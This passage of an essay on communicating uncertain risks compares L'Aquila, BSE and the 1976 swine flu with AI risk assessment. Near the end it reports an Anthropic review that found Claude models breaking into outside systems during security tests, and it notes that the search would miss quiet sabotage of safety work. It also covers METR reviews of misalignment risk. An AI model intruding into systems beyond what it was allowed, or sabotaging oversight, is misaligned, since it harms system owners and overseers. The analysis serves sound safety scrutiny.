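- The same lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss how AI agents should behave, including in high-stakes decisions. According to *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026), the companies taking part included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal.
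- In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out beside a survey of 734 residents. The centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, describes heavy use of AI alongside serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.
- In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day assembly in spring 2026. It was for stakeholders, not a random sample of the public, and University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a proper citizens' assembly was among the ideas to come out of it.

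These exercises show that ordinary people will take part in long discussions of AI and can turn their concerns into proposals. They provide much less evidence about extinction, because most dealt with existing products and services. Whoever pays for such an event also influences its topic. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a multinational poll about chatbots that Meta and the Stanford lab worked on together. Its results may well have been useful to Meta, but people who discuss how a chatbot should behave aren't deciding whether the company should build a more powerful one.

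The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, more modestly aims to make citizens' deliberations part of international talks on AI.

A global assembly would answer the Kenyan farmer's complaint better than any national law. But if organisers drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. Those two governments matter most, and they might ignore the result. Some members might also be afraid to contradict their own government.

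The choice of speakers would matter too. Soares's evening at Harvard suggested that one good speaker can sway newcomers, so organisers who invited only one side might in effect choose the assembly's conclusion. Letting each camp pick half the speakers would reduce this problem, but it could also make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.

### What a vote can't settle, and what an expert can't

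A vote can't settle whether a safety test would catch a model that was trying to deceive its testers, or whether a slowdown would lower the chance of catastrophe, because what people believe doesn't change the answer. An expert may have a firm opinion on whether curing Alzheimer's ten years sooner is worth a 1% chance of extinction, but her training can't settle that question and gives her no more right than a truck driver has to impose her answer.

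Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, uses a similar distinction to sort out which tasks suit an assembly. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and they can judge afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are badly suited to investigating a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Since there is no time to convene an assembly in an emergency, Xiyue suggests that one should agree in advance on what officials may do.

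This is a sensible division, but some questions fall on both sides of it. Suppose an assembly decides that no company may take more than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Experts then have to judge whether a planned model meets the limit, and one puts the chance at one in 10,000 while another puts it at one in 20. Officials must still decide which expert to believe, and the wrong choice could mean banning a harmless model or permitting a disaster.

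The assembly would also have to decide how to weigh those two mistakes, since that is a question of value, for the reasons Rudner gave. It might, for example, let a company go ahead only if at least nine in ten independent experts put the chance below the limit. It would then need some advice from people who already know the field to decide who counts as an independent expert.

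## What happened when officials managed fear of other risks?

Governments had to decide what to tell frightened people about uncertain dangers long before AI. Courts and inquiries have examined three of these decisions in enough detail to compare what experts believed at the time with what the public heard. Officials in Italy in 2009 and in Britain from the late 1980s tried to keep people calm about dangers that turned out to be real. US officials in 1976 urged everyone to take precautions against a danger that never came.

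### L'Aquila

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy. Residents were nervous, partly because a laboratory technician claimed he could predict a big one. On 31 March the civil protection department convened its Major Risks Commission in the city. According to Eos, the commission's main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule one out.

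Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had recorded an interview in which he said the tremors were a good sign because they were discharging energy. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine, he recommended a local red. Most experts say his reassuring claims were false. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 tremor, so a few months of small tremors can't discharge that much energy.

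A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April. It killed more than 300 people, injured over 1,600 and destroyed nearly 65,000 houses, according to Science Chronicle (2016). People in L'Aquila had traditionally gone outside after a strong tremor. Relatives of some victims later testified that they had stayed in bed that night because of what officials had told them.

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Physics World reports that he sentenced each of them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Billi denied this. In his 943-page explanation of the verdict, he blamed them for failing to analyse the danger properly and for taking part uncritically in a "media operation"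 that the head of civil protection had ordered.

Science Chronicle also reports that Billi faulted the scientists for ignoring a 1995 paper's claim that a major earthquake was certain to strike L'Aquila by 2015. But in April 2009, about 300 weeks of that period remained. On that evidence alone, even someone who fully believed the paper would have put the chance for any particular week at about one in 300, which a commission could fairly call small.

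In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut the sentence of the official, De Bernardinis, to two years. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reports that the judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious". Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* says they acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 deaths but not the other 13. Residents outside the court shouted "shame", according to Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*. A year later Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

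The courts finally held the official responsible for reassuring the public and cleared the scientists, who had said only that a major earthquake was unlikely but possible. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, thought this was too lenient on the scientists. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports his argument that the commission's chairman had asked the other experts about the idea of discharging energy and none had answered. "Why didn't anyone object to this?" he asked. It's a fair question even if their silence wasn't a crime. When an official speaking for their commission misstates their subject, scientists have a good reason to correct him publicly.

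Residents were advised to relax, whatever kind of building they lived in. Hearing the commission's full conclusion would have helped them decide what to do. Someone in a modern, reinforced building could reasonably have decided that a small chance wasn't worth a cold night in the car, while someone in an old stone house could have gone outside.

### BSE

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in November 1986. It destroys the brain, and it spread through cattle feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. Sheep had carried a similar disease for over two centuries, apparently without harming anyone who ate them, so many scientists were optimistic. In February 1989 a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the risk to people appeared remote, but added that the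 implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong.

A minister told Parliament in 2001 that his predecessors had known from 24 February 1988 that civil servants saw a possible link between BSE and human health, and had not told the public (Hansard, 2001). Those ministers did ban the suspect feed in July 1988 and, in November 1989, the use of cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs in human food. But they kept telling the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, after vets had found a similar disease in a pet cat, the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

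On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. All were unusually young for the disease, and they had most likely caught it through exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed about 180 people in Britain.

The inquiry that followed, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, concluded in October 2000 that the government hadn't lied. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports the inquiry's finding that ministers believed the risk was remote and were so preoccupied with preventing alarm that they repeatedly reassured people without explaining that BSE might infect them. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake. It also criticised officials for citing the Southwood report, a provisional opinion, as though it had settled the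 matter.

According to a passage quoted in The Independent, officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that BSE would never kill anyone, even though many of them could see objectively that it might. Carlsmith described a similar gap in himself between accepting an argument about AI and feeling its force. The officials seem to have based what they said on the feeling, and so presented a remote chance as no chance at all.

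Dorrell's announcement destroyed trust almost overnight. Within a week, McDonald's had stopped selling British beef in its British restaurants, and the European Union had banned exports of it. The Phillips Inquiry found that people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about risk. This did the most damage when the government was telling the truth. Beef was probably safer after 1996 than it had been for a decade, because ministers now kept older cattle out of the food supply, but people had reason to doubt them because their earlier assurances had proved false.

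The distrust spread to other subjects. When shops began selling genetically modified food in the late 1990s, opponents reminded people of what ministers had said about beef. The next government set up the Food Standards Agency so that advice about food would no longer come from the ministry that looked after farmers. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that the agency was giving the independent and straightforward advice that people hadn't had during the crisis. It's hard to say how much of the wider distrust came from BSE, because the government at the time was unpopular for many other reasons.

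Reassurance probably weakened the precautions as well, because an abattoir worker who keeps hearing that beef is safe has less reason to take care to remove every piece of spinal cord. According to Hansard, the inquiry found serious failures to enforce the safety measures, though it blamed them partly on ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation.

The ministers had reason to fear alarm. If Sunstein is right about probability neglect, many people who heard of a remote chance of a fatal brain disease would have reacted as though it were likely, and farmers might have gone bankrupt over a danger that didn't exist. But keeping quiet only postponed the alarm, and by the time it came, people had lost confidence in the ministers who were trying to calm them.

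### Swine flu

American officials may have made the opposite mistake in 1976. That January, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died after an overnight hike. Most had an ordinary strain, but some, including the man who died, had a virus that scientists associated with pigs and with the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another. Health officials searched for outbreaks elsewhere in the world and by March had found none.

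*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. A committee of outside experts met on 10 March at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, and few expected a severe one. The experts gave Neustadt and Fineberg these figures afterwards, but nobody mentioned them at the meeting because the figures were personal judgements, not scientific results.

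The estimate then grew more alarming as it moved up through the government:

| Date in March | Source | How likely | How bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most of the experts, privately | 2% to 20% | Probably mild |
| 13th | Memo by David Sencer, head of the CDC | "Strong possibility" | Gives the death toll of 1918 |
| 15th | Note by David Mathews, the health secretary | "There will be a major flu epidemic" | A million American deaths |
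| 24th | President Ford's announcement | "A very real possibility" | Nobody knows exactly |

Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that it would be as severe as 1918 give a 0.04% chance of both. When Mathews asked for the probability, an official told him it was "unknown". He took this to mean it was above zero, and thought no politician could later tell voters that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

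Sencer has defended his part in this. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Millar say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which gives the 1918 death toll near the top of its list of facts.

The memo also combined two decisions that officials could have taken separately. The government had about two weeks to order a vaccine, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. It had months to decide whether to inject anyone. But Sencer asked for a single decision to make the vaccine and give it to the whole population. He listed four options and, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, presented three of them in a way that invited rejection. A White House aide called the memo "a gun to our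 head", because it would leak if the President turned it down.

Committee member Russell Alexander had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea, since a jab takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. The objection was serious, as leading sceptics later said people could have been vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, which might have been too slow.

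Ford wanted to hear from the scientists himself, so his staff invited a group to the White House, without Alexander. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He offered to wait in his office in case anyone wanted to express doubts in private, but nobody came. One expert later regretted not saying that they should hold off until they were sure the threat was real. Most of the people Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had assumed that Ford had already decided. Goldman's point about experts who follow one another applies here. The show of hands was much weaker evidence than it looked, because most people in the room would have raised their hands anyway.

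Ford announced that the government would buy enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child". In the two months after this public commitment, 15 scientists took part in an exercise designed to draw out their honest estimates. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, reports that they put the chance of further outbreaks at 10% and thought an epidemic would probably resemble the milder ones of 1957 and 1968.

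Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC then explained that among people in their early seventies, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a jab. Officials had known this beforehand but hadn't warned the public, because they feared that fewer people would come forward. Although the campaign relied on alarm, officials had also tried to avoid causing it, and that attempt failed within a fortnight.

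### Was the alarm a mistake?

In November doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, in recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October and January, of whom 532 had recently had the vaccine. About a fifth of Americans had been vaccinated, but they made up nearly half of the cases. Sencer and Millar still described the cause as unclear in 2006, although the Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee had by then concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link. Neustadt and Fineberg give early estimates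 of about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every two million, which would mean roughly 400 cases and 20 deaths.

Those deaths turned out to be for nothing, but that doesn't show that vaccinating people was a bad decision. The 1957 flu pandemic killed around 70,000 Americans, or about one in 2,500. Suppose that in 1976 there was a 10% chance of another like it, and that the vaccine would have prevented half the deaths. Vaccination would then have reduced an average person's chance of dying by one in 50,000, which is 40 times the risk of dying from the side effect. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the benefit would still have been eight times the risk.

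By this measure, the experts' private estimates could have justified vaccination, so a President who quoted them honestly could still have recommended it. The case for vaccinating straight away is much weaker if health departments could have stored the vaccine and given it quickly after a second outbreak, because people would then have had most of the benefit without the risk. Each month without another outbreak also made a pandemic less likely, and below a chance of about 0.25%, vaccination would have killed more people than it saved.

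But nobody in the government had estimated the probability of a pandemic, so there was no estimate to lower. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, argues that as long as Ford's advisers told him a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, nothing that happened over the summer could give him a reason to change course. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, were proud of having refused to give the President a number.

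According to the same chapter, another committee member, Reuel Stallones, reasoned that vaccinating everyone would serve public health whether or not a pandemic came. Not vaccinating would do no harm if there was no pandemic, but would be a disaster if there was one. In Margolis's terms, this is "better safe than sorry" reasoning, because it ignores the possible downsides of the precaution. Alexander came closer to noticing them when he argued for caution about putting foreign material into 200 million people.

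Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That rule is reasonable if overreacting costs only money, but less helpful if overreacting can also kill people.

### What people didn't hear

In each country, the public heard mainly the part of the experts' assessment that supported what officials wanted people to do. In L'Aquila, people heard that they could relax, but not that nobody could rule out a major earthquake. In Britain, they heard that the risk was remote, but seldom how serious the consequences would be if the scientists were wrong. Americans heard that a pandemic was a very real possibility, but not that most of the experts put the chance of one at 20% or less. Ford was the most candid, since he said that nobody knew how serious the threat was, but he gave people no idea how likely it was.

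The missing information mattered because people could choose whether to sleep outside, avoid beef or refuse a vaccine, and the right choice depended partly on their own circumstances.

The Americans discovered their error much sooner than the British. Their programme tracked side effects, and officials stopped it within about a month of the first reports from Minnesota. British ministers kept reassuring people for eight years after civil servants first raised the possible danger to human health. One reason may be that officials who recommend an unusual measure expect to have to defend it, which gives them more reason to look for signs of trouble than officials who say that everything is fine.

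### Hindsight and the choice of cases

We can't tell from three cases whether reassurance or alarm is the worse mistake, especially since all three are famous because they went wrong. If one series of tremors in 50 ends in a major earthquake, an official who tells every town to relax will be right 49 times out of 50, and no one will examine those 49 statements in court. Successful warnings are also easy to overlook, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen.

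Different cases could support the opposite lesson. Krause, a former head of the US institute for infectious diseases, supported mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and critics later accused him of responding too slowly to AIDS. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he accepts that he and his colleagues may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS. An official who had learned only from swine flu to distrust alarm would have been badly prepared for AIDS.

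Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The pet cat of 1990 seems ominous now, but it would be a curiosity if no people had fallen ill. The death toll can mislead in the same way. In 2000 some researchers still thought BSE might kill more than 100,000 people in Britain, so it would be wrong to judge the ministers of 1988 as though only about 180 lives had been at risk.

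The reassurance did not cause all the harm that followed it. Most people who died in the L'Aquila earthquake would probably have been indoors whatever De Bernardinis had said. Some of the people who died from BSE may well have caught it before vets identified the disease. The clearest harm from reassurance in Britain was the loss of trust.

Officials may not read an inquiry's report even when its lessons are sensible. The Phillips report ran to 16 volumes. Within a year Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of its three authors, complained at a science festival that the people handling a foot-and-mouth outbreak had overlooked it. Just Food quotes his fear that it would become a "£26m doorstop".

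### How AI differs

Officials could keep experts' doubts about BSE and swine flu largely out of public view, but they can't do this with AI, because anyone who hears Vance say that Americans shouldn't be scared can read Hubinger's estimate the same day. However, AI companies choose which of their test results to publish, which keeps much of the evidence behind such estimates from the public. The closest parallel to the warnings that ministers kept quiet in 1988 would be a worrying safety test result that a company didn't publish.

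People also have much less power to protect themselves from AI than from an earthquake. A family in L'Aquila could leave the house, but nobody can avoid the effects of superintelligence by refusing to use a chatbot. People can use an honest assessment of AI risk mainly as voters, and they have to weigh a policy's effects on everyone, not only themselves.

The experts in 1976 could learn from three pandemics in living memory, and their private estimates differed only about tenfold. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ much more, so an official who wanted to report an assessment and not just a conclusion would have to report the disagreement too.

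People would fear swine flu much less if it didn't arrive that winter, but warnings about AI could take decades to test. Coxon's colleagues spoke of the end of the decade. If no disaster has happened by the start of 2031, many people will probably remember the warnings the way Americans remember swine flu, even though a few quiet years prove little. If officials reassure people and an AI system then kills thousands, the public may stop believing officials about harmless systems too, as Britons stopped believing them about beef.

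## How can assessment and reaction be kept apart in practice?

Officials who want to report an assessment as well as a conclusion need a routine for keeping the two apart. American regulators have been trying to develop one since the early 1980s, and people who evaluate AI models have begun to use something similar. Someone reading a frightening headline can use most of the same routine.

### Two reports on the same problem

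By 1980, companies and environmental campaigners both suspected US agencies of bending the science on dangerous chemicals to fit the regulations they wanted. Congress asked for advice, and the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended that agencies clearly separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. It divided assessment into four steps. Scientists ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to, and then combine the answers into a description of the risk. Officials weigh costs and politics only after the assessment is finished.

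The committee advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, although people often remember its proposal as one to isolate the scientists. It wanted each agency to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, so that outsiders could see where the science ended and policy began.

The boundary is hard to find because the evidence doesn't settle every question an assessor has to answer. Suppose 10% of rats get tumours at 1,000 times the dose that people get from their food. If harm rises in proportion to dose, about one person in 10,000 will get a tumour. If doses below some threshold are harmless, there may be no tumours at all. The experiment can't show which is right, so the assessor has to choose a rule. The committee wanted agencies to adopt written guidelines for such choices in advance, which would make it harder to pick a rule because it gave a convenient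 answer.

Thirteen years later, another committee of the same council had the opposite worry, that experts could carefully assess the wrong question. According to *Understanding Risk* (1996), describing a risk involves "complex, value-laden judgments", and the people affected often have essential information that technical experts lack. The committee therefore wanted experts, officials and citizens to discuss what to study and what the results meant while the analysis was still going on.

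A case from northern England supports the point about information. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, and officials first expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks. Some lasted for decades. Scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but the fells are peaty. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, describes an experiment in which scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a treatment. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the fells would do poorly in pens and spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

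There is less evidence that the 1996 approach works. *Understanding Risk* admits that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success. It also accepts that worries about the cost are legitimate.

Still, the two recommendations fit together well. A legislator considering a waiting period for new AI models needs to know the chance of catastrophe with and without it, and experts who never speak to her may well give her a single p(doom). She should help choose the question but not the answer, and the best way to keep her from influencing the answer is for the experts to publish their estimates before she announces her policy.

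### Words with numbers attached

Readers can misunderstand an assessment even when experts have kept it separate from their reactions. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

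The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, tries to prevent this with a fixed vocabulary:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

It rates *confidence* in a finding on a separate five-step scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Likelihood and confidence can easily differ. For example, someone could call an AI catastrophe this decade very unlikely but add that they have low confidence in that judgment.

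The vocabulary works better for the writers than for the readers. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and two colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were less extreme than the panel intended, even when they could consult the table. Budescu's team later found the same tendency in 24 countries. People came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

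This kind of misreading makes dangers like AI catastrophe seem more likely than the expert meant. If an expert means 3% and writes "very unlikely", many readers will probably assume a much higher figure. The scale also stops at 1%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would get the same label as one in a million. Writers on AI would do better to print the number next to the word, and to use odds such as "one in 5,000" for small chances.

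### Low, but for how long?

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers of its own models. The report breaks its argument into dozens of claims and grades each in words. One grade, "somewhat unlikely", isn't on the climate panel's scale, so readers can't use that scale to give it a probability range. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day.

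METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave different answers to questions that most coverage of AI risk runs together:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026? | Probably yes |
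| Why? | Mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training |
| Did Anthropic's evidence rule misalignment out? | No, it was "far from adequate" for doing so confidently |
| Would Anthropic's methods have revealed a higher risk? | METR wasn't confident that they would |

A newspaper could truthfully run the headline "Independent evaluators agree AI risk is low" or "Evaluators find Anthropic's safety evidence far from adequate". Someone who saw only one would badly misjudge what METR thinks.

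The reason in the second row matters most for the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's model has a 20% chance of having dangerous goals, but only a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 0.02%. A second company's model could easily cause a catastrophe but has only a 0.02% chance of having dangerous goals, so its risk is also 0.02%. Now suppose each company trains a successor that is just as likely to have dangerous goals, but would have at least a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The first company's risk rises to at least 2%, while the second company's stays at 0.02%.

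METR thinks Anthropic's models are more like the first one. AI companies are trying hard to make their models more capable, so a risk that is low for this reason may not stay low for long. This is why Hubinger could say that present models pose little risk and still put the chance of a catastrophe within a decade above 10%. He had expressed both views earlier, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he remained very worried about later ones.

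People can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment, which put the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development at "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude, and noticed that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a major field.

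By November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the newer July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

The weak point is that outsiders can see only part of the reasoning. Anthropic could veto the October review, though it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of its assessment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much more access and could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid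 helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take the conclusions on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to work out what a good test would be.

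### Five steps with a headline

In September Fox LA ran the headline "Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'". Suppose a schoolteacher reads it and feels sick. She can follow much the same routine as the institutions on one sheet of paper.

She begins by stating the claim and its time span. The headline is missing a date and the kind of AI involved, but Hubinger explained in his posts that he meant the next decade, and superintelligence rather than present models. She writes, "By September 2036, an AI far more capable than today's will have killed nearly everyone, if companies and governments carry on much as they are." She added the last clause herself because he attached no condition and she needs one to think about policy.

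Next she writes down her probability estimate and her reasons for it. She thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, a 20% chance that people lose control of it if it is built, and a 25% chance that nearly everyone dies if they lose control. Multiplying these gives 2%. She isn't sure of any of these figures, and using the lowest and highest values she finds believable gives a range of about 0.5% to 6%. She can now see that her estimate differs from Hubinger's, but not which step they disagree on. If he has published his reasons, she can look for that step, and if he knows more about it than she does, she should move her estimate towards his.

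It would have been better for her to make her estimate before seeing his number. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. If even a meaningless number can shift estimates this much, "over 10%" from an expert probably raised hers by more than his knowledge warrants. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make an estimate too low, because people tend to set each probability too low when they forget that it assumes the earlier steps have happened.

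Then she names what would change her mind, and METR's review suggests a good candidate. If evaluators stop saying that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and start relying on safeguards instead, the main current reason for calm will be gone. She gives this shift a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. So her 2% estimate should rise to about 4% if the shift happens and fall to a little over 1% if it doesn't. It also helps to write down what shouldn't change her mind, such as another employee of the same company repeating the same warning.

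Before she does anything, she asks whether she would react differently if her estimate were 0.2% instead of 2%. She finds that she would feel just as sick. Her nausea is evidently a response to the words "kill all humans" and not to the probability, so it is no evidence that 2% is right or wrong. On policy, she would want companies to report dangerous incidents even at 0.2%, but would support halting the training of new models only at 2% or more. Only her view on halting training depends on the estimate, so that is the one to reconsider when the estimate changes.

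A reaction that stays the same isn't always a mistake, since she may mostly be angry that nobody asked her.

She chooses an action only at this point. She might write to her representative in support of incident reporting, set a diary reminder to review the sheet in January 2028, and stop reading about AI in bed. Someone else with the same 2% might reasonably do nothing. Leaving this step until last matters because people find it harder to lower their estimate once they have taken a public stand, and because the officials planning for swine flu in 1976 had never written down a probability that they could lower as quiet months passed.

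### Does any of this help?

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of less than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, look for evidence against their view, and adjust as news came in. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the error in their probabilities, were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

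That is a modest improvement, roughly from 0.20 to 0.18 or 0.19, but it is large for an hour's work, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything but the course. But the forecasters were answering questions about elections and wars that would be settled within months, so the course may help less with a question about 2036. Forecasting skill also has clear limits, since many of the superforecasters who badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament had earned that title in the same project.

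Other experiments support individual steps. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general knowledge questions and say how sure they were. When people first wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, their confidence better matched how often they were right. Writing down a reason in its favour made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. The teacher should therefore use more of her sheet for why 2% might be mistaken than for why it seems right.

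The evidence for asking about a number ten times smaller is only indirect. Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the new-looking one offered more, at $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, at $27 against $19. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another figure to compare it with. A 2% chance of extinction is probably just as hard to judge by itself, and asking about 0.2% provides a comparison.

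All these experiments measured accuracy or prices, so they don't show whether writing down a credence makes a frightened person calmer or a complacent one more careful.

### Where the line blurs

Some words are hard to classify as assessment or reaction because using them both states a fact and expresses approval. Calling a medicine safe means that its risks are small enough to accept, and a pharmacist can call a drug safe even if it kills a few people every year. Two people who agree exactly on how often a model misbehaves can therefore disagree about whether it is safe. "Low" has the same problem in a milder form. A one in 10,000 chance of almost anything sounds low, but the same chance of killing eight billion people would mean 800,000 deaths on average. Philosophers who write about inductive risk would add that someone had to decide how much evidence was enough before using either word.

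When an assessor calls a system "safe" or a risk "low", readers can ask what number or test result the word is based on, and then judge for themselves whether that result is acceptable. This works less well for "harm" and "catastrophe", because the assessor has to decide what counts as a harm or a catastrophe before measuring it.

Existing worries also influence what people investigate. Anthropic, for example, searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents, and a later one of about 481 million, which found four in all and nothing else as bad. The rate is roughly one incident in 47,000 transcripts or one in 120 million, depending on which search a journalist quotes. The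 first figure is closer to how often such a test went wrong when the model might have had internet access, because the second search also included huge numbers of records unrelated to hacking.

After finding break-ins, Anthropic widened its search to look for more. The larger search first picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only those. This first stage wasn't designed to flag a model that quietly did bad work on a safety experiment without going online. The search is therefore good evidence about break-ins but hardly any evidence about that kind of sabotage.

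The same is true of the teacher's sheet of paper. She wrote down a credence for extinction because a headline about it had upset her, and she has never written one for an AI-assisted attack on her local hospital or a cure for her mother's Parkinson's disease. She could correct this a little by adding a few outcomes that weren't in the news that week, including some good ones.
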